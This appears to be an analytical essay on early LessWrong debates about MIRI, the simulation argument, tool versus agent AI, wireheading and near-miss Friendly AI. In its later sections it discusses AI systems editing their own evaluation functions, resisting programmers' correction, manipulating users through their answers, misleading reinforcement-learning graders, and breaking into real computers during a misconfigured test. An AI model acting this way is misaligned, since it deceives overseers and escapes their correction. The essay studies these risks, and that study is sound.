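The defender then asked whether Bostrom and FHI belonged with the magicians too. The critic's side classed them as philosophers, who at least make arguments that others can check, and examined Bostrom's simulation argument. Bostrom argues that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisation becomes able to simulate minds like ours, almost none of those that can runs many such simulations, or we are almost certainly in a simulation.

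The first objection was that many simulated beings would notice where their simulator had taken shortcuts. The defender answered that such evidence would only help show which of the three possibilities is true, leaving the argument intact. The second, more fundamental objection was that copies need not all count equally, as with the code for locating an observer. If two computers run the same mind with a thin layer of insulation between them, removing the insulation leaves one computer with thicker wires, and it is hard to say whether a mind has disappeared.

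Another commenter thought it "insane overconfidence" to be 99% sure that counting copies is wrong, given how badly the alternatives do in simple cases. If nine of ten otherwise identical rooms are blue and a person wakes in one of them with eyes closed, odds of nine to one on blue seem right. The critic's side had found a real assumption, but Bostrom's paper states it and argues for it.

From this example, the critic's side drew a charge of false precision against philosophy in general. Philosophers make guesses without noticing, the argument ran, just as they once took Euclid's geometry to be the only possible kind. Chain together six such guesses, give each a generous 1 in 100 chance of being right, and the conclusion has a chance of

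(1/100)^6 = 10^(−12).

The multiplication is valid only if the guesses are independent, so that learning that one is right doesn't change the odds of the others. Guesses that come from the same picture of the world tend to be right or wrong together. If the first has a 1 in 100 chance and each later one is 90% likely given those before it, the chance that all six are right is about 1 in 170. The calculation also works only if the argument needs all six guesses and its conclusion cannot be true for some other reason. It also has the false precision it was meant to expose, because nobody had measured the 1 in 100.

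Karnofsky had made a more careful version of the complaint. He thought the institute's scenario required many things to go a particular way, and that there was an over 90% chance its idea of Friendly goals would end up irrelevant or nonsensical. Muehlhauser replied that the case rested on only four claims: machines will eventually do most tasks, they will not necessarily do what we like, research can improve the odds, and it should begin now. If each claim is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 41%. However, the claims only support research on AI risk in general, and give no reason to prefer one group over another to do it.

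### What became of the institute and its field

The critic's side was confident that the whole movement would look very silly in a hundred years. The defender replied that everyone looks silly after that long, including Newton, who spent years on alchemy. The critic's side answered that Newton's methods also found some truths.

In 2016 MIRI researchers published a paper on logical induction, a way for a computer to assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. The method treats the probabilities as prices in a betting market. The researchers proved that no bettor with an efficient strategy can win unlimited money at those prices while risking only a limited amount. A theorem is the kind of test the critic's side had asked for, and this one answered a question the institute had been working on since 2012 or earlier, but it did not make any AI system safe.

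In 2020 MIRI announced that a research push it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. In January 2024 it said it had turned to public warnings because it thought research on aligning AI was very unlikely to succeed in time. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argued for stopping the development of superhuman AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

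The critic correctly predicted that the institute would not solve the problem. MIRI says the problem is too hard for anyone to solve in the time left, which would explain the failure as well as incompetence would. MIRI's change of course has also made its record less useful to donors. Sabien, who works there, told a questioner that past projects were a poor guide because the group planned to try things it had never done. The exception was the book, which had also been new to the group and gave some evidence that it could succeed at unfamiliar work.

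Karnofsky changed his mind about much of this. He had assumed that experts had good reasons not to worry about AI risk, but by 2016 he had concluded that no established field contained the relevant experts. That year Open Philanthropy, which he helped to lead, gave MIRI $500,000 despite strong reservations about its research. Open Philanthropy cited good effects outside the published work, including MIRI's early and detailed account of the problem of giving AI the right values. In 2017 it granted MIRI $3.75 million, partly because a respected machine learning researcher had praised logical induction, which was at last a result from the institute that an outsider could check.

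His view of feedback also shifted. In 2012 he had faulted the institute for lacking feedback, but in 2022 he argued that advanced AI could deprive everyone of ordinary feedback. Engineers learn about cars from tests and small accidents, but an AI might behave well while people can still correct it and differently once they can't.

Meanwhile the field grew far beyond MIRI. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, where Karnofsky went to work in 2025, all employ safety researchers, and in 2023 the British government founded an institute to test advanced models. Some of this growth traces back to the Singularity Institute, which popularised the problem years before most academics took an interest. Many people who later worked on the problem first learned of it on LessWrong. In the 2012 debate, a commenter who was not confident that the institute's research would succeed called publicity its most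 important contribution.

Much of the growth had other causes. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) reached readers the institute had not, though he had discussed these questions with its staff for years. Governments became far more interested after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and would probably have worried about such systems even without LessWrong. The institute plausibly brought the work forward by some years, but nobody has a good estimate of how many.

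The institute may also have brought the danger forward. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, their first major investor, through its Singularity Summit. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funded and with influencing the decision to start OpenAI. He thought Yudkowsky had perhaps done more than anyone to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. Altman was not a neutral judge, and DeepMind might have found another investor. But Karnofsky had warned in 2012 that the institute's work would increase the risk of extinction if it had any effect on it, though he was thinking of its plans for Friendly AI rather than the introductions it would make.

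## Do AI systems pursue outcomes in the world or in their own models?

Karnofsky worried about a Friendly AI that would act on the world by itself to achieve a goal its makers had given it. Dmytry doubted that anyone knew how to give an AI such a goal. The usual example on LessWrong was the paperclip maximizer, a machine that examines every possible action and takes the one that leads to the most paperclips, even if it must turn the planet into a paperclip factory. The user cousin_it used this example to show newcomers that a machine could be deadly without human motives or anything they would call intelligence. Dmytry replied that someone should first define a maximizer of anything real, for a machine with senses and unlimited computing power but no ready-made counter of the world's paperclips.

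### The wing in the simulator

Dmytry compared this with a program that improves an aircraft wing. The program changes the wing's shape, tests it in a fluid simulator and keeps the changes that help, repeating this a huge number of times. Its goal is a number that the simulator calculates, so if a bug gives some absurd shape zero drag, that shape is the best answer.

Dmytry thought people moved from discussing this program to discussing one that improves a real wing without noticing how much the second program has to do. It has to build an internal model of the world and use it to compute the results of its possible actions. It also has to work out which part of the model stands for the wing, improve that part and then get the new wing built. Philosophers use the term "symbol grounding problem" for the task of connecting symbols to the things they stand for.

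Dmytry argued that practical AI has goals that refer to its internal representations, and that a real-world paperclip maximizer was an unsolved design, not the default. Such goals make an AI prone to wireheading, which means satisfying a goal by altering the measure of success instead of achieving what the measure was meant to track. An AI told to make paperclips might put one in a box of mirrors and count infinitely many, or edit the counting code. Dmytry stressed that these are correct solutions to the goal as written, and that engineers have to add constraints to rule them out.

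Other LessWrong writers ran into the same difficulties. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, predicts by Solomonoff induction and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. According to *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, it can optimise only the input it receives, so it would hack its input channel if it got the chance. *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT*, a post about agents with preferences about the histories of whole programs, acknowledges that it seems hard to detect humans, or even paperclips, in an arbitrary physics program. Dmytry was right that nobody could write down a goal about real paperclips, but that doesn't settle whether AI systems would leave the world alone.

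Dmytry also disliked the phrase "really powerful optimization process" as a substitute for "AI", because it suggests large effects on the surroundings. A more capable AI could have smaller effects. If two AIs both try to solve a problem while disturbing the world as little as possible, and differ only in speed, the faster one can search more solutions and find one that disturbs less. The example is sound, but it depends on somebody giving the AI the goal of minimizing disturbance.

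### An AI with a deadline

In *Deadlines and AI theory*, Dmytry argues that even an AI with a well-defined goal could not simply maximise it, because it has to respond in real time. It can compare the options in a multiple-choice question, but an invention with 1,000 variables, each with ten possible values, has 10^1000 versions, more than a civilisation could check even if it filled the galaxy with computers. An AI of any size therefore needs shortcuts that generate promising options, and will often have to replace its real goals with ones that are quicker to calculate.

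More computing power makes good shortcuts more valuable. Dmytry's example is sorting a list. In t steps, the simple method bubblesort can handle about √t items, while quicksort can handle about t/W(t), where W is a function that grows roughly like a logarithm. With a million steps, bubblesort can sort about 1,000 items and quicksort about 88,000. With a trillion steps, the figures are about a million and about 41 billion.

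Dmytry thought this was a serious problem for Friendly AI, because an AI with perfectly friendly motives might replace the goals its makers had proved friendly with simpler ones that would probably have friendly results. It might expect a smarter but less reliable version of itself to do more good. A commenter answered that the AI could use such "pragmatic" goals for ordinary tasks but not when modifying itself. Someone, apparently Dmytry, replied that an AI under this restriction might not improve much, however much hardware it had.

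The same writer described a programming contest in which entrants had to separate two textures in an image. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, there are 2^10,000 possible answers. The organisers ranked programs by accuracy, but the writer's program never calculated its own accuracy, since it did not have the right answers. It used a method loosely based on human vision. The commenter insisted that one can still describe any such program as maximising a utility function:

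u(x) = 1 if x is what the program does, and 0 otherwise.

This is true but useless for prediction, because the function contains a complete copy of the program.

The argument weakens the institute's hope of proving an AI friendly, since the proof would have to cover every shortcut as well as the goal. It is less reassuring about the danger, because chess programs beat every human player even though they can't search every possible game either.

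### Advice instead of action

The wing program gives its design to engineers, who decide whether to build it. Karnofsky wanted advanced AI to work the same way. As he described them, a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool shows it to the user with its likely consequences and some alternatives, as Google Maps suggests a route without driving the car. He thought tools were safer than agents, even an agent built on the best Friendliness theory anyone could reasonably hope for, and that the institute increased the risk by encouraging people to build agents.

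Muehlhauser's concession about unclear writing also applied to this objection, and Yudkowsky answered the objection in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He argued that a driver can judge a route at a glance, but people could not check a plan that a far more capable system had picked from an enormous number of possibilities. To summarise the plan usefully, the system would also have to know which consequences its users cared about, which brings back much of the Friendly AI problem.

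Commenters in *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* discussed how a system that only answers questions could still manipulate the person asking. One thought the system would have to be designed as an agent to do this, because a tool would tend to choose its answer separately from choosing how to present it, so a programmer would have to add the manipulation on purpose. The same commenter admitted that this defence needed increasingly specific assumptions about how people would build powerful AI.

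Karnofsky described the software of 2012 accurately, and Yudkowsky's reply applies mainly to plans too complicated for anyone to check. But it has turned out to be easy to turn one design into the other. A language model that answers questions in a chat window can also act on its answers once a developer connects it to a web browser or a command line.

### The Game of Life paperclipper

cousin_it gave the strongest answer to Dmytry, arguing that an AI with an accurate enough model of the world can use it to predict what each action would do, pick one and carry it out. That action changes the world even if the AI's goal refers to the model.

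The example was a paperclipper in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead and all change by the same simple rule. People have built working computers from these cells. The paperclipper would contain a complete description of the grid, including itself, and would try to prove what each possible output would do to the grid. When it found an output that leads to enough paperclips, it would write that output to a register and stop. Machinery on the grid, connected to the register, would then act on it.

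Dmytry suggested that this machine might wirehead by sending a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid, into its own memory to overwrite the goal so that it counted as achieved. cousin_it answered that the program is searching for a number that satisfies an equation. A number that would cause something to change the equation later does not satisfy the present one, so the program moves on to the next number. Another commenter added that an accurate map has separate entries for an event and for its own record of that event, so a goal can refer to the event itself.

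This reply is correct and refutes any claim that wireheading is inevitable. Dmytry complained, with some justification, that nobody had written the equation down. Dmytry also asked whether the machine could tell apart two states of the world that look identical in its model. In cousin_it's example, no two states look identical because the model is complete. A real AI is a tiny part of its universe and learns about the rest through sensors, so a warehouse of paperclips and a good fake could look the same to it. But an AI that plans to put up the fake can still predict that it will be a fake, and score the plan accordingly.

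A commenter objected that the paperclipper takes no input from its surroundings, and cousin_it conceded the point. The first machine could build a second one that senses the world and modifies itself, but cousin_it called this "not really satisfying" because it leaves the whole problem to the first machine. Nobody yet understood how an AI should sense the world or modify itself. The commenter thought that each machine added to the chain weakened the case that the last one would still make paperclips.

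Dmytry also conceded that someone could set up a narrow program so that whatever it found in a simulation also happened in the real world. A program might design a virus in simulation while an attached laboratory produced and released it. It would not wirehead, and it could kill everyone. Dmytry considered this beside the point, since the program would no more want anything in the real world than a thermostat does. But the virus would be just as deadly whether or not the program wanted anything. A goal that refers only to a model is harmless as long as nobody connects the result to the world, and people usually build such programs because they want to use the result.

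### A chess program that can edit itself

Dmytry's clearest example of wireheading is a chess program, which scores positions with an evaluation function and chooses the move that leads to the best score. Dmytry wrote that if the list of legal moves includes changes to the evaluation function, the program will break itself. The same would happen to a theorem prover that could edit its axioms.

Suppose the best ordinary move leads to a board that the program scores at 0.9. Editing the scoring function uses up a turn and leads to a board that the current function scores at only 0.4, but the edited function will return a billion.

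| Move | Score by the present function | Score reported after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary move | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Edit the evaluation function | 0.4 | 1,000,000,000 |

V is the function the program now uses to score moves, s(a) is the board after move a, and V_a is the function the program has after that move. If the program maximises V(s(a)), it compares 0.9 with 0.4 and plays chess. It makes the edit, and so breaks itself, only if it maximises V_a(s(a)), because it then compares 0.9 with a billion.

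Which of these a programmer gets depends on the implementation. Many chess programs try out a move on a board in memory, call the evaluation function and then take the move back. If trying out the edit overwrites the function, the program will call the new version and get a billion, so Dmytry's prediction is right for someone who carelessly adds the edit to an existing program. Keeping a copy of the original function and always calling that copy avoids the problem. Dmytry wrote that nobody had built an example that would not break its goals if given the chance, but few people had any reason to try.

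A program that scores every future by its present function will also give a low score to futures in which its programmers change that function, if the change would make it play worse by its present standard. This gives it a reason to prevent the change if it can. The same design that prevents wireheading therefore leads to resistance to correction, which is one of the things the institute feared.

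Dmytry also gave the example of people, who use contraception and pornography to satisfy drives that evolved for other purposes. But people have still changed the rest of the world considerably while doing so.

### Missing Friendly AI by a little

Dmytry also had an argument for people who accept that an AI could pursue goals in the world. In the draft post *The AI design space near the FAI*, Dmytry argues that a near-miss AI, one meant to be friendly but wrong in some detail, could be worse than an AI whose makers never thought about friendliness. The near-miss AI's goals still concern humans. An AI that truly loves mankind might conclude, through a chain of reasoning too long for anyone to follow, that people should be put down like old, sick dogs, and release a virus that makes them intensely happy until they die. Another might cut a person's brain in two to satisfy the slightly different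 desires of each half.

Dmytry expected such failures because software is never right the first time. Developers run a program, see what goes wrong and fix it, and they could not write even an autopilot that was safe on its first flight. Proofs help with small components such as the circuit that adds numbers in a processor. Dmytry compared the designs close to Friendly AI to a minefield with many dimensions. A ball fills 52% of the smallest cube around it in three dimensions but only about 0.25% in ten. So when many details have to be right together, nearly all the surrounding designs miss the target, though the geometry doesn't measure how bad a miss would be.

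Dmytry offered evolution as the only known example relevant to an AI that ignores people. Evolution was not guided by concern for anyone's welfare, yet it produced humans, who sign treaties against whaling and keep lists of endangered animals. Perhaps a superhuman AI would also prefer not to destroy a complex system that it could not restore, and leaving humanity alone would take only a tiny share of its resources.

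A commenter answered that "random AIs will very nearly all kill us", because most goals require action, action takes resources, and people and their surroundings are the resources nearest to where the AI starts. The commenter thought an AI would exterminate people even if doing so were only slightly convenient. Dmytry objected that a goal can be bounded. For example, an AI that wants to know the laws of physics might find them and stop. Dmytry added that more matter may not help, because a signal can travel only 0.3 millimetres in each cycle of a processor running at a trillion cycles a second, so a very large computer spends much of its time waiting for signals. Another commenter replied that even an AI that only liked looking at fractals could use every atom in the galaxy as a pixel.

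The objection about bounded goals is good, but it doesn't show that people would be safe from an AI with an unbounded goal, which would benefit from almost any extra resource. Evolution is also weak evidence for Dmytry's side. A commenter pointed out that humans descend from social primates, whose way of life rewarded some concern for others, and people have driven many species to extinction while protecting a few.

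The disagreement comes down to a few quantities. Give extinction a value of zero, a good future a value of G and a near miss a value of −L. Let s be the chance that an attempt at Friendly AI succeeds, n the chance that it ends in a near miss and q the chance of a good future if the first powerful AI comes from people who made no such attempt. Then the attempt is worthwhile if

(s − q) × G > n × L.

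With s at 10%, q at 2% and n at 5%, the attempt is worthwhile unless a near miss is more than 1.6 times as bad as a good future is good. Dmytry's case holds only if q or n × L is high. One commenter thought a near miss was unlikely because people would fail by a wide margin and build an AI that just killed them. Another thought Dmytry's examples of near misses all sounded better than dying.

In the October 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy recorded, MIRI's side wanted to know how many possible AIs close to Friendly AI would be worse than a paperclipper, and how much extra effort it would take to avoid them. They expected to find out by trying to build the systems rather than through philosophy, which would be dangerous if Dmytry was right that such AIs surround Friendly AI.

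A commenter on Dmytry's draft remarked that nobody is trying to build a random AI, and that whatever succeeds will probably represent humans in some way and tend to interact with them. This has held up well. Today's leading models learn from human writing, and their developers then train them to be helpful, so AIs no longer divide clearly into those that aim at human welfare and those that have no concept of it.

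### Graders and real targets

Dmytry found it "really dubious" that anyone could make an AI that would carry out vague requests in the real world. Current models do this routinely, and nobody had to define the goal formally first. Much of their training is reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour a grader scores highly, so it is unclear whether a model has learned to pursue what its developers wanted or what the grader rewards.

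Researchers could test this by teaching a model that its grader rewards one thing and its users want another, then observing which one it does. If longer training made the model do what the grader rewards more often, Dmytry would be partly right, since the model would increasingly pursue the measure of success instead of what it was meant to measure.

Wireheading by seeking the grader's approval could do harm, unlike the kind in which a machine edits a number in its memory and stops. The grader is outside the model, so the model has to act to get its approval, and sometimes the easiest way to do that is to mislead the grader.

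A goal that refers only to a simulation can be just as dangerous. Suppose the instructions for a security test tell a model that it is attacking simulated computers, but someone has mistakenly connected the test to the internet. If the model treats this description as true, its goal refers only to simulated computers, but it still breaks into real ones.

Dmytry's distinction between a goal in a model and a goal in the world might describe what happens inside such a system, but it would not protect the computers' owners. Connecting the wrong cable or leaving a setting unchanged is also the kind of ordinary mistake Dmytry expected from software developers.
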